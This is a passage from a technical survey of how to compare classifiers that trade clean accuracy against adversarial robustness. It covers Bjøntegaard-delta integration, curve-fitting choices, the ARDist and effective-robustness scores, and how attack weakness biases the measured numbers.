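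Both 5.0 and 2.5 are correct. A user who needs a certain clean accuracy can use 5.0 to see how much more robustness method 2 offers, while a user who needs a certain robustness can use 2.5 to see how much more clean accuracy it offers. The first figure is about twice the second because robust accuracy falls by about two points along the curves for each point of clean accuracy gained.

The bitrate saving that goes with a given PSNR gain is not constant. In Bjontegaard's data, a gain of 0.5 dB consistently went with a saving of about 10%, so he thought one figure would be enough. In ITU's example, about the same gain goes with a saving of 37%. BD-PSNR and BD-rate are also easy to mix up. *SineLoRAΔ* describes BD-rate as the gain in performance at a given rate, which is what BD-PSNR measures.

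The two readings can even favour different methods. Suppose that the trade-off curves of methods S and T are straight lines:

| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust setting | (74, 60) | (80, 62) |
| Most accurate setting | (90, 44) | (90, 32) |
| Robust points lost per clean point gained | 1 | 3 |
| Average robust accuracy for clean accuracies of 80–90% | **49** | 47 |
| Average clean accuracy for robust accuracies of 44–60% | 82 | **83.3** |

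On average, S is 2 points better at equal clean accuracy, but T is 1.3 points better at equal robust accuracy. The lines cross at 84% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and T is ahead below that clean accuracy and S above it. The comparison at equal robust accuracy includes robust accuracies from 54% to 60%, which S reaches only at clean accuracies below 80%. S does worst against T in that part of its curve, and the comparison at equal clean accuracy leaves it out.

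### Crossing curves and missing overlap

An average can also hide a crossing, as it does with S and T. At 80% clean accuracy, T is 8 points more robust than S, and at 88% it is 8 points less robust. If both methods stopped at 88%, Δ would be zero, even though most users would have a clear reason to prefer one.

Herglotz and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in video coding. One coding tool had a BD-rate of −0.08%, but the curves crossed at about 39 dB, so the tool saved bits on one side of that point and used more on the other. Another tool's effect averaged 14% but ranged from about 5% at low quality to 20% at high quality. They recommend plotting the difference between the curves along with the average. The equivalent plot for classifiers shows g₂(x) − g₁(x) against x. If there is only room for numbers, researchers can divide the range and report an average for each part. In the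 invented example, the gain averages 4.0 points between 86% and 88% and 6.0 points between 88% and 90%.

If the methods have no range in common, Δ is undefined, even when one method is obviously better. For example, a method with settings at (91, 56), (92, 55) and (93, 53) dominates every setting of method 1, but the two methods' ranges overlap in neither clean nor robust accuracy, so neither reading gives a result. Dominance between sets shows which method is better, but not by how much.

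A small overlap is more misleading because the formula still gives a number. When Herglotz and colleagues (2023) compared a neural codec with a conventional one, only one of the conventional codec's four points lay in the shared range. The BD-rate was about −49% with four points per codec and −43% with every available point. To detect such cases, they divide the length of the shared range by the length of the two codecs' combined range. In the invented example, this ratio is 50% for clean accuracy and 85% for robust accuracy, so the horizontal reading uses more of the data.

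Extending the curves beyond the measured points would create an overlap, but it is risky. For example, a cubic through the earlier TRADES results on CIFAR-10 for β = 5, 4, 1 and 0.2 ends at 89.56% clean accuracy. Extended by less than 2 points to 91.31%, the clean accuracy at β = 0.1, it predicts a robust accuracy of 31.3%, almost 5 points above the measured 26.5%. ITU likewise describes integrating only where the measured ranges overlap.

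Comparing three or more methods in pairs can also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each pair has its own shared range. Using one range that all the methods cover prevents this, since Δ is then the difference between the average heights of the two curves.

### One cubic or several

A cubic through four points can swing far above or below them, especially if the points are unevenly spaced. For example, a method might have settings at (80, 51), (81, 50.8), (82, 48.5) and (90, 42). The cubic through these points falls to about 31% near a clean accuracy of 87.5%, then climbs back to 42%. Its average height from 80% to 90% is 39.7%, compared with 46.3% if straight lines join the points. This 6.6-point difference is larger than the gap between the two invented methods.

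Engineers at Sharp reported unexpected BD-rates from cubic fits in 2008, and standards groups later switched to piecewise cubic Hermite interpolation (PCHIP). PCHIP fits a separate cubic between each pair of neighbouring points and chooses the slopes so that the curve never rises where the data fall. Akima interpolation, another piecewise method, sets the slope at each point from the slopes around it.

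Herglotz, Kränzler and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bjøntegaard*, tested these methods on six videos and two codecs. They fitted curves to four quantisation settings and compared them with measurements at the settings in between. The errors in predicted bitrate were:

| | Single cubic | PCHIP | Akima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error with PSNR | 0.63% | 0.42% | **0.37%** |
| Mean error with SSIM | 9.13% | 1.71% | **1.12%** |
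| Largest error with SSIM | 110% | 9.3% | **7.4%** |

SSIM is a quality measure that levels off near its maximum, which makes the curve harder to fit. Herglotz and colleagues (2023) later found no significant difference between PCHIP and Akima in the final Bjøntegaard delta, so either is a reasonable choice.

Barman and colleagues show that the choice between a single cubic and PCHIP can change the result substantially. For one video, the BD-rate was −69.5% with a single cubic and −25.4% with PCHIP, while the average quality difference barely changed, from 4.88 to 4.92. Quality was measured by VMAF, a score designed to predict viewers' opinions. Several popular open-source programs still used the single cubic. ITU treats a result as more reliable when both fits give similar values.

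PCHIP also does well on the TRADES results. Suppose that researchers had tested only β = 5, 4, 0.2 and 0.1, which leaves a wide gap in the middle. At 87.01% clean accuracy, the point reached by β = 1, the three fits predict:

| | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Straight lines | 42.5% |
| Single cubic | 46.5% |
| PCHIP | 44.7% |
| Measured | 44.7% |

The close match is partly luck, but the single cubic's error of almost 2 points matters when two methods differ by only a few points. Adding a setting in the middle is safer than relying on any of these fits.

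Even with a good fit, either the horizontal or the vertical gap can be unreliable where the curve is very flat or very steep. Between β = 4 and β = 5, one point of robust accuracy corresponds to about 3 points of clean accuracy, so a small error in robust accuracy causes a large error in the horizontal gap. Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, one point of clean accuracy corresponds to more than 6 points of robust accuracy, so the vertical gap is sensitive to small errors in clean accuracy.

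A different problem arises when the points are out of order, as in the experiment that raised the training budget partway through training. Robust accuracy there was highest at a clean accuracy of 78.17% and lower on either side. PCHIP can fit robust accuracy as a function of clean accuracy, but not clean accuracy as a function of robust accuracy, because a robust accuracy of 50.89% corresponds to clean accuracies of both 80.66% and about 77.6%. The solution is to remove dominated points first, not to sort the two columns separately, which would pair accuracies from different classifiers.

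Video coding tests also give a rough idea of how many settings are enough. When Herglotz and colleagues (2023) switched one coding tool on or off, the mean error in the BD-rate was 0.47 percentage points with two settings, 0.09 with three, 0.08 with four and 0.04 with six. When they compared different codecs, the mean error with four settings was about 0.5. Three or four well-spaced settings may therefore be enough to draw a smooth trade-off curve. Classifiers may need more, because retraining a network at the same setting gives a slightly different point, and PCHIP passes through every point, so the curve includes this random variation.

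### Comparing at one clean accuracy

A simpler option is to compare the methods' robustness at one clean accuracy. Δ is the average of this difference over the shared range. In the invented example, the comparison needs no fitted curve at 86%, 88% or 90%, because both methods have a setting at each of those accuracies.

Researchers usually compare randomised smoothing methods at the same noise level σ, but the same σ can lead to very different clean accuracies. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) propose tuning the noise in training and certification until each method reaches a chosen clean accuracy, then comparing the average certified radius (ACR).

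They illustrate the problem with Gaussian and uniform noise on CIFAR-10, using certified radii in the ℓ1 norm:

| | σ | Clean accuracy | ACR in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.25 | 76.40% | 0.430 |
| Uniform noise | 0.25 | 86.40% | 0.331 |
| Uniform noise | 1.00 | 75.20% | **0.967** |

At equal σ, Gaussian noise has a higher ACR than uniform noise, but its clean accuracy is 10 points lower. When both have a clean accuracy of about 75%, uniform noise has more than twice the ACR, and the remaining 1.2-point difference in clean accuracy is too small to explain that gap. This agrees with earlier theory that uniform noise is the best choice for ℓ1.

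Small mismatches matter more when methods are close or the curve is steep, as it is for TRADES at low β. Researchers can reduce them by tuning the settings more finely or interpolating between the two nearest points. Interpolation depends much less on the shape of the curve than integrating over a wide range does.

The chosen clean accuracy can decide the winner if the curves cross. T beats S at 80% and loses at 90%, so a paper that reported only one of these levels could favour either method. Nandi and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing methods at seven levels, from 45% to 75%. Their own method combines Gaussian and uniform noise, and the strongest baseline adds a penalty for inconsistent predictions on noisy copies of an image. In the ℓ2 norm, the results are:

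| Target clean accuracy | Baseline ACR | Nandi and colleagues' ACR |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.762 | **0.769** |
| 50% | 0.762 | **0.768** |
| 55% | 0.761 | **0.762** |
| 60% | 0.734 | **0.742** |
| 65% | 0.707 | **0.708** |
| 70% | **0.648** | 0.637 |
| 75% | 0.545 | **0.556** |

These points are also enough to calculate Δ, with ACR in place of robust accuracy. Joining them with straight lines gives the new method an average lead of 0.003 in ℓ2, less than half a per cent of the baseline's average. In ℓ1, where the method benefits from uniform noise, the average lead is 0.039. The averages show that nearly all the improvement is in ℓ1, but only the table shows that the baseline is the better choice for a user who needs 70% clean accuracy and cares about ℓ2 attacks.

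## Distance from a curve fitted to other models

Integrating the gap between two methods requires several operating points for each, but many papers publish only one. A new method with a single point can still be scored by its distance from a reference curve fitted to the results of many earlier methods, one point per method. One such score, ARDist, was designed for the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A similar measure, effective robustness, comes from research on photographs that differ from the training data but haven't been altered by an attacker.

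### How ARDist works

*Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, the paper that introduced ARREST, calculates the accuracy robustness distance (ARDist) in three steps:

1. Collect the clean and robust accuracies of existing methods and the new one at a fixed perturbation budget.
2. Fit a cubic polynomial that predicts robust accuracy from clean accuracy.
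3. Measure the shortest distance from the new method's point to the curve. Count it as positive if the point is above the curve and negative if it is below.

For CIFAR-10, the paper used 22 published models and ARREST itself, with robust accuracy from AutoAttack at 8/255. The fitted curve is

c(x) = 0.00009877x³ − 0.3922x² + 63.82x − 2600

where x is clean accuracy in per cent. The shortest line from a point (p, q) to the curve meets it at a right angle, so it lies along the curve's normal. The paper's code finds the meeting point by solving

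q − c(x) + (p − x)/c′(x) = 0

where c′ is the slope of the curve.

ARREST is at (90.24, 50.20). The curve's height at a clean accuracy of 90.24% is 37.9%, so ARREST is 12.3 points above it vertically. But the curve is steep there, and its nearest point is much closer, at (87.03, 48.75). The differences are 3.21 points of clean accuracy and 1.45 points of robust accuracy, which gives

ARDist = √(3.21² + 1.45²) = 3.52

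AWP, at (85.57, 54.04), is 2.9 points above the curve vertically. The nearest point on the curve is about (84.6, 51.9), and AWP's ARDist is 2.31.

The table below lists the paper's main CIFAR-10 results. The curve heights and vertical gaps are calculations from the printed equation.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Height of curve | Vertical gap | ARDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 87.14 | 44.04 | 48.5 | −4.5 | −1.50 |
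| LAS-AT | 86.23 | 53.58 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 2.24 |
| AWP | 85.57 | 54.04 | 51.2 | 2.9 | 2.31 |
| S²O | 85.67 | **54.10** | 51.1 | 3.0 | 2.41 |
| LBGAT | 88.22 | 52.18 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 2.71 |
| ARREST | **90.24** | 50.20 | 37.9 | **12.3** | **3.52** |

ARREST also ranks first on CIFAR-100, where the paper fitted a separate cubic to 13 published models and ARREST. It has an ARDist of 7.17, followed by LBGAT at 6.64 and LAS-AT at 3.19.

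The paper presents the sum of the two accuracies as a measure of absolute performance and ARDist as a measure of performance relative to existing methods. An ARDist of zero means that a classifier is about as robust as earlier work would suggest for its clean accuracy, not that it matches the best earlier classifiers. The curve runs through the middle of the 22 published CIFAR-10 models, 15 of which are dominated by another model in the list. AWP has a clearly positive score even though S²O dominates it.

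### Vertical, horizontal or normal distance

The direction of measurement strongly affects the margins. ARREST's vertical gap is more than four times AWP's, but its ARDist is only about one and a half times AWP's. The direction can also change the ranking. LAS-AT has a larger vertical gap than S²O and AWP, but a smaller ARDist than either.

This could not happen with a straight reference line of slope m, because the normal distance would be the vertical gap divided by √(1 + m²), and that divisor would be the same for every classifier. A curve's slope changes, so the ratio between the two distances changes too. ARREST is above a steep part of the curve, where a large vertical gap corresponds to a short normal distance, while AWP is above a much flatter part.

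The vertical and horizontal gaps mean the same as they do between the curves of two methods. For ARREST, the horizontal gap is 4.0 points, because the curve reaches a robust accuracy of 50.20% at a clean accuracy of 86.3%. The horizontal gap does not exist for AWP, LAS-AT, S²O or LBGAT, because their robust accuracies are all above the curve's maximum of 52.1%. The normal distance always exists, but it mixes points of clean accuracy with points of robust accuracy and is harder to interpret.

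ARDist also depends on the scale of the axes. It treats one point of clean accuracy and one point of robust accuracy as equal lengths, which is a choice. If one robust point counts as two units of length, the distances become 3.8 for ARREST, 4.2 for AWP and 4.4 for S²O, so ARREST falls to third place. If one robust point counts as half a unit, ARREST's distance is 3.0 and AWP's is 1.3. The vertical gap avoids this problem because rescaling an axis multiplies every classifier's gap by the same factor.

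Both directions require an exchange rate between the two accuracies. For ARDist, one point of robust accuracy is worth 1/|c′| points of clean accuracy, where c′ is the slope at the nearest point of the curve. That rate is about 2.3 clean points for AWP and 0.45 for ARREST. For the harmonic mean, it is 2.5 for AWP and 3.2 for ARREST. The two metrics therefore use similar rates for AWP, but their rates for ARREST differ sevenfold, which is why ARREST beats AWP on ARDist and loses to it on the harmonic mean.

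ARREST has 3.84 points less robust accuracy than AWP, so it has the larger vertical gap only if the curve falls by more than 3.84 points between AWP's clean accuracy of 85.57% and ARREST's of 90.24%. The printed curve falls by 13.3 points over that range, so ARREST has the larger gap.

### The ends of the curve

The printed curve peaks at a clean accuracy of 84.0%. Below that, its height falls to 46% at a clean accuracy of 80% and 22% at 75%, and it would be negative at 70%. This fall comes almost entirely from the cubic formula, not from how classifiers behave, because only one of the 23 fitted models has a clean accuracy below 84%.

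To the left of the peak, a classifier can raise its score by becoming less accurate. The earlier experiment that increased the training budget partway through training shows how far this can go. These are the ARDist values calculated from its results:

| Later training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ARDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | **80.66** | 50.89 | 1.3 |
| 12/255 | 78.17 | **50.99** | 3.5 |
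| 14/255 | 73.92 | 50.28 | 7.1 |
| 16/255 | 69.51 | 49.58 | **11.1** |

The network trained at 16/255 has lower clean and robust accuracy than every other network in the table, but it has the highest score, three times that of ARREST. ARDist is therefore consistent with dominance only where the reference curve slopes downwards. Many networks in the literature are outside that range, including most of the ResNet-18 networks in earlier sections with clean accuracies from 78% to 84%.

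At the other end, the curve is so steep that robust accuracy barely affects ARDist. The paper's ordinarily trained WideResNet-34-10 has 95.37% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, yet its calculated ARDist is −0.6, better than the −1.50 of ordinary PGD training. That value extrapolates the curve beyond the fitted models, whose clean accuracy reaches only 91.51%, but the problem also appears within the fitted range. The defence BAT, at (91.20, 29.35), has an ARDist of −0.69, which is better than MART's −0.92 at (83.62, 50.98), even though BAT has 21.6 points less robust accuracy and only 7.6 points more clean accuracy.

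Researchers could prevent the first of these failures by restricting the slope of the reference curve so that it never rises, or by refusing to score any classifier outside the range of the fitted models. The second failure is harder to avoid, because a steep curve may accurately describe the models in the list.

### Which models define the curve

ARREST's distance from the curve is the largest of the six methods in the table, even when the cubic is refitted to only the other 22 models. The distance is then about 3.4 instead of 3.52. Including ARREST in its own reference curve looks circular, but a fit moves towards each point it includes, so this should raise the curve near ARREST's clean accuracy of 90.24% and reduce the vertical gap. The refitted curve is indeed lower there, at about 36.7% compared with 37.9% on the printed curve. The distance still falls because the refitted curve is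 slightly higher around a clean accuracy of 87%, where it is closest to ARREST.

So the circularity hardly affects ARREST's result, but it matters more for later papers. If each one adds its own method and refits the curve, their scores will be measured from different curves and will not be comparable. Reusing the printed equation avoids this, though its coefficients are rounded. Rounding the coefficient of x² alone can move the curve by up to 0.4 points at a clean accuracy of 90%.

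The choice of the other models has a much larger effect. At the right-hand end of the CIFAR-10 curve, only four published models have a clean accuracy of 90% or more, and their robust accuracies are between 29% and 37%. Three of the four use WideResNet-28-10, while 18 of the 22 published models use the deeper WideResNet-34-10. The steep fall that gives ARREST its large vertical gap therefore depends on a few fairly weak defences, most of which use a smaller network than ARREST does.

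The same problem is worse for the CIFAR-100 curve. Two of its 13 published models have almost no robustness, with operating points of (69.51, 2.80) and (73.94, 0.04). The only other points above a clean accuracy of 66% are LBGAT, at (70.25, 26.73), and ARREST, at (73.05, 24.32). The curve passes between these two pairs, with a robust accuracy of 11.6% at ARREST's clean accuracy. If the paper had left out defences that AutoAttack almost completely defeats, LBGAT and ARREST would probably have been close to the curve instead of far above it.

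Architecture can affect the score as much as the training method. The paper also reports results for ARREST on ResNet-18, where it reached (86.63, 46.14). Calculating ARDist from the same CIFAR-10 curve gives −1.3, almost the same as ordinary PGD training on WideResNet-34-10. ARREST scores 3.52 on that larger network. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) provides a similar comparison for a method that trains a network to represent an attacked image in the same way as the clean one. With its two main components in place, the method reached (85.51, 49.30) on ResNet-18 and (88.27, 47.98) on WideResNet-34-10. The ARDist values are −1.1 and 0.8, so it is below the curve on ResNet-18 and above it on WideResNet-34-10.

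Extra training data has an even larger effect. The ARREST paper tested a method called RST, which adds images with automatically generated labels, and then combined it with ARREST:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ARDist (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARREST | 90.24 | 50.20 | 3.5 |
| RST with extra data | 91.62 | 54.81 | 7.0 |
| ARREST with RST's extra data | **93.17** | **55.73** | **8.8** |

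RST alone, which uses extra images, scores twice as high as ARREST without them. The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where both methods use the extra images and ARREST adds 1.8. The paper does not give ARDist values for these networks and focuses on methods without extra data. A later author who applied the printed equation to a network trained with extra data could easily mistake the benefit of the data for a better trade-off.

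### How the curve ages

Even if every new paper reports its results honestly, a fixed curve goes out of date as networks improve. The July 2026 data in VanillaBench, Bunzel's comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, show how far the field has moved from the 2023 curve. The last three columns are calculations:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Height of 2023 curve | Vertical gap | Normal distance |
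|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 98 robust models | 87.49 | 53.44 | 47.7 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Most robust model | 93.6 | 75.28 | 18.5 | 56.8 | 25.0 |

A classifier with the average accuracies of these 98 models would have come second in the 2023 table, between LBGAT and ARREST. This average slightly understates the change, because the curve bends downwards and so the average of points on the curve falls below it.

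The most robust model, a WideResNet-94-16 with a modification called MeanSparse, is about 57 points above the curve vertically and 25 points from it by normal distance, but neither number is informative. The vertical gap relies on extending the curve two points of clean accuracy beyond the fitted models, to a robust accuracy of 18.5%, which matches no recent classifier. The nearest point on the curve is at about (84.6, 52.0), so the normal distance compares the model with classifiers whose clean accuracy is 9 points lower.

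The curve's ageing also affects comparisons between new methods. If two methods are both far above the curve, their nearest points on it tend to lie around its peak, where the slope is close to zero, so clean accuracy has little weight in the score. A score designed to reward a better balance between clean and robust accuracy could therefore end up ranking two strong modern classifiers mainly by robust accuracy.

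Refitting the curve keeps it relevant but changes every published score and could reverse rankings. ARREST leads AWP by vertical gap because the curve falls steeply between 86% and 90% clean accuracy. Newer models that keep high robust accuracy at 90% clean accuracy would make this fall smaller, and AWP would lead if the fall were less than 3.84 points. A score based on a reference curve is therefore complete only with the curve's equation, list of models and date. Keeping the curve current also requires new models, and Bunzel notes that the newest one in RobustBench dates from 2024.

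### Effective robustness

Researchers who study natural distribution shift have used reference curves on a larger scale. In a natural distribution shift, the data a classifier is later used on differ from its training data without any attacker being involved, for example because new photographs were collected in another way. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models and found that more accurate models usually do better on the shifted images too. A high score on shifted images may therefore reflect general accuracy rather than special resistance to the shift.

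They illustrate this with two models. Model a scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and model b scores 90% and 76%. Model b is better on both, but it loses 14 points to the shift while model a loses only 5. To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. Effective robustness is a vertical gap, in percentage points.

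They fit β only to models trained on the usual data without any technique for improving robustness. First they transform both accuracies with the logit function,

logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x))

and then they fit a straight line to the transformed values. Converting back gives

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where expit is the inverse of logit, and w and b are the slope and intercept. The transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 80% to 89%. It also keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%, which a cubic does not.

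If w = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, the expected shifted accuracy is 70.8% for model a and 84.5% for model b. Effective robustness is 4.2 points for model a and −8.5 points for model b.

Effective robustness thus ranks model a higher even though model b dominates it. This is deliberate, because the measure asks whether a technique helps beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy. But it also means that a technique can raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness:

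τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f is the original model and f′ is the same model after the technique has changed it. They regard a technique as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

Their results for adversarially trained models show why the second condition is needed. One test set consists of short runs of similar video frames, and a model is right only if it labels every frame in a run correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but among the ResNet-50 versions, average relative robustness was −8.5 points. Adversarial training made the models less sensitive to small changes between frames, but it lowered their general accuracy so much that the original networks still labelled more runs correctly.

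The two measures can also both be positive. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained network with added denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, apply the same two conditions to models fine-tuned on only a few thousand images and find that techniques often fail to satisfy both. They also report how well β fits the standard models on each dataset, since distance from a poorly fitted curve means little.

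### The baseline depends on the training data

The baseline β assumes that one standard test set fairly measures ordinary accuracy for every model. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) study a case where this assumption is false. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using a second version of the ImageNet test set as the shifted data.

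The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models, and so seemed more robust, when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy. When it showed accuracy on a YFCC test set instead, the ImageNet models were mostly above. A model scores lower on a standard test set unlike its training data, which lowers the shifted accuracy expected of it and so raises its effective robustness.

Shi and colleagues solve this by using both test sets. Their baseline is

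β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

where x and y are the accuracies on the two standard test sets. On logit scales this is a plane instead of a line. For models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (another collection of captioned images) or on mixtures of the two, the change was large:

| | One standard test set | Two standard test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained on ImageNet-R (R²) | 0.216 | **0.982** |
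| Mean error in predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R | 9.23 points | **1.32 points** |
| Average effective robustness of LAION models, four shifts | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |

The apparent advantage of the LAION models disappears when the baseline accounts for their training data. Shi and colleagues found a similar result for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models. On one shifted version of CIFAR-10, the effective robustness of the ImageNet models fell from 3.91 points to 0.56.

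Their solution requires knowing each model's training data, which many companies do not publish. It also needs a separate test set and many trained models for each data source. Even so, the result points to a possible problem with ARDist, whose curve takes only clean accuracy as input. Extra training images gave RST a score of 7.0 when measured from a curve fitted to models trained without them, and a baseline that ignores training data will count that as a better trade-off.

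### What carries over to adversarial robustness

The idea of an expected robust accuracy extends easily to adversarial attacks, but the method of estimating it does not. Under many natural shifts, shifted accuracy rises regularly with standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues report that a straight line explained 95% to 100% of the variance on three of their four tests with newly collected data, and 83% on the fourth. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which studies when such trends hold, gives ℓ∞ attacks as an exception. Ordinary training produces little or no robustness to these attacks, while several defences produce a good deal.

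On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, a baseline fitted only to undefended models would therefore be close to zero everywhere, so a classifier's effective robustness would roughly equal its robust accuracy.

Smaller attack budgets do not obviously help. Taori and colleagues tested ImageNet models against four weak PGD attacks, using ℓ∞ budgets of at most 2/255 and ℓ2 budgets of at most 0.5. AlexNet, with 56.5% clean accuracy, averaged 24.1% accuracy under these attacks. ResNet-50, with 76.1% clean accuracy, averaged 21.2%, and EfficientNet-B5, with 83.1%, averaged 35.2%. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255 had 62.4% clean accuracy and averaged 60%. The adversarially trained network clearly stands out, but a line fitted to the networks without adversarial training would predict little.

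The baseline for adversarial robustness has to come from defended models instead, as it does in ARDist. A score of zero then means that a model has made typical progress compared with earlier defences, not that it is undefended. What counts as typical depends on which defences the researchers included.

Whether the baseline slopes up or down also depends on the collection of models. Points from one method trained at different loss weights usually slope downwards, while points from models that differ mainly in network size and training data may slope upwards. A mixed collection can have almost any shape. By calculation from the printed equation, the ARDist cubic explains only about 72% of the variance in robust accuracy among its own 23 CIFAR-10 models, even though a cubic has two more coefficients than a straight line.

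If the baseline slopes upwards, higher clean accuracy raises a classifier's expected robustness, so a classifier can improve on both measures and still lose effective robustness. If the baseline slopes downwards, higher clean accuracy lowers the expected robustness, so improving either measure raises the score. A downward slope is therefore better for ranking classifiers that people might use, while an upward slope suits the narrower question of whether a technique adds robustness beyond what general accuracy brings. The ARDist curve slopes upwards below 84% clean accuracy and downwards above it, so it combines both kinds of score.

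Taori and colleagues also found an irregular baseline for ImageNet-A, a set of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on these images, while among much stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They fitted one line to models below ResNet-50's accuracy and another to models above it. They also note that a baseline may depend on properties other than standard accuracy, such as architecture. For adversarial robustness, this suggests fitting a separate curve for each network and type of training data, or adding network size and the amount of data to the formula. Either would need many more models than the 22 used for ARDist. Shi and colleagues suggest using a baseline only if it fits well enough.

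Relative robustness is easier to adapt because it compares a method with its own starting point on the same network and needs no curve. For adversarial robustness, the comparison must also include the change in clean accuracy. ARREST gains 3.10 points of clean accuracy and 6.16 points of robust accuracy over ordinary PGD training on WideResNet-34-10, so it dominates its starting point. Adding newer models to the list will not change this conclusion.

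## How errors in attacks, samples and fits reach the final number

All of these scores are computed from measured accuracies, which contain errors. A weak attack makes measured robust accuracy too high. A limited test set or chance variation in training can push either clean or robust accuracy up or down, and fitting a curve adds more error. Methods in recent papers often differ by a few tenths of a point, so even small errors can change their ranking.

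### How far attacks fall short

A measured accuracy–perturbation curve is only an upper bound on the true one. Since the true curve is intractable to compute for a large network, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compare each attack with the best result of many attacks combined. For each image they keep the smallest distance that any attack finds, and these distances form an ensemble curve. If A is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the ensemble curve reaches zero, an attack's optimality is

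(A·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A·ε₀ − area under the ensemble curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. The rectangle A·ε₀ is the area that would remain if no perturbation worked. Optimality is 1 for an attack that matches the ensemble on every image and 0 for one that finds nothing within ε₀.

Suppose the ensemble finds the distances 0, 2, 4, 9 and 15 from the five-image example, while a single attack finds 0, 2, 6, 12 and 15. The rectangle is 0.8 × 15 = 12, and the areas are 6 for the ensemble and 7 for the attack. The attack's optimality is 5/6, or 83%, and its area is 17% too large. In general, the area is too large by a fraction

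(1 − optimality) × (A·ε₀ / ensemble area − 1)

The image that is hardest to attack sets ε₀, so the rectangle can be several times as large as the ensemble area. If it is five times as large, an attack with 99% optimality still overstates the ensemble area by 4%.

AttackBench tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. On CIFAR-10, the best single attack had an average optimality of 97.6% in ℓ∞, 92.9% in ℓ2 and 93.2% in ℓ1. The single-step attack FGSM scored 62.9% in ℓ∞.

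*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of the benchmark, reports that the same attack can perform very differently in different software libraries. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, has an optimality of 90.9% in one implementation and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to a default setting that makes the weaker version restart its search five times, using up the allowed passes before it can try small budgets. Implementations can also differ in running time. On one defended network in ℓ2, two versions of APGD reached 96.0% and 95.7%, but the first took 709 seconds and the second 277.

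Since no single attack was best on every image, *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) builds ensembles under a fixed limit on passes. Its algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds passes to whichever attack gains the most optimality per extra pass. It can also add random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. The paper chose the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. The average optimality on those 13 was as follows, with the AutoAttack row calculated from the paper's results for each network:

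| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 97.83% | 97.14% | 99.23% |
| Ensemble, 4,000 passes | 97.83% | 98.83% | 99.29% |
| Ensemble, 12,000 passes | **98.94%** | **99.56%** | **99.57%** |

Tripling the passes helps most in ℓ1 and least in ℓ∞, where AutoAttack is already close to the ensembles. AutoAttack stops working on an image once an attack succeeds, so the number of passes it uses depends on the network. On the 13 networks in ℓ∞, its average ranged from 192 to 6,691 passes per image for a single budget.

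These percentages are relative to each paper's own pool of attacks, so they can't be compared between the two papers. *Adversarial Frontiers* includes only gradient-based attacks in its pool and warns that it may overrate defences that obstruct gradients. An attack with an optimality near 100% nearly matches the best of its pool, but that best may still be far from the true curve.

### When attack error biases a comparison

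If an attack overstates two classifiers' robust accuracy by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct, but unequal errors bias the comparison. Wang and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 include both cases. Cons-AT trains a network to give consistent predictions on attacked copies of an image. RAAT, their own method, weakens the training attack on images near the decision boundary, and RAAT++ combines RAAT with MART's loss.

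| | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.81 | 46.74 | 5.07 |
| TRADES | 52.14 | 47.62 | 4.52 |
| Cons-AT | 53.20 | 47.72 | 5.48 |
| MART | 53.61 | 46.70 | 6.91 |
| RAAT | 54.55 | **47.94** | 6.61 |
| RAAT++ | **54.87** | 47.50 | 7.37 |

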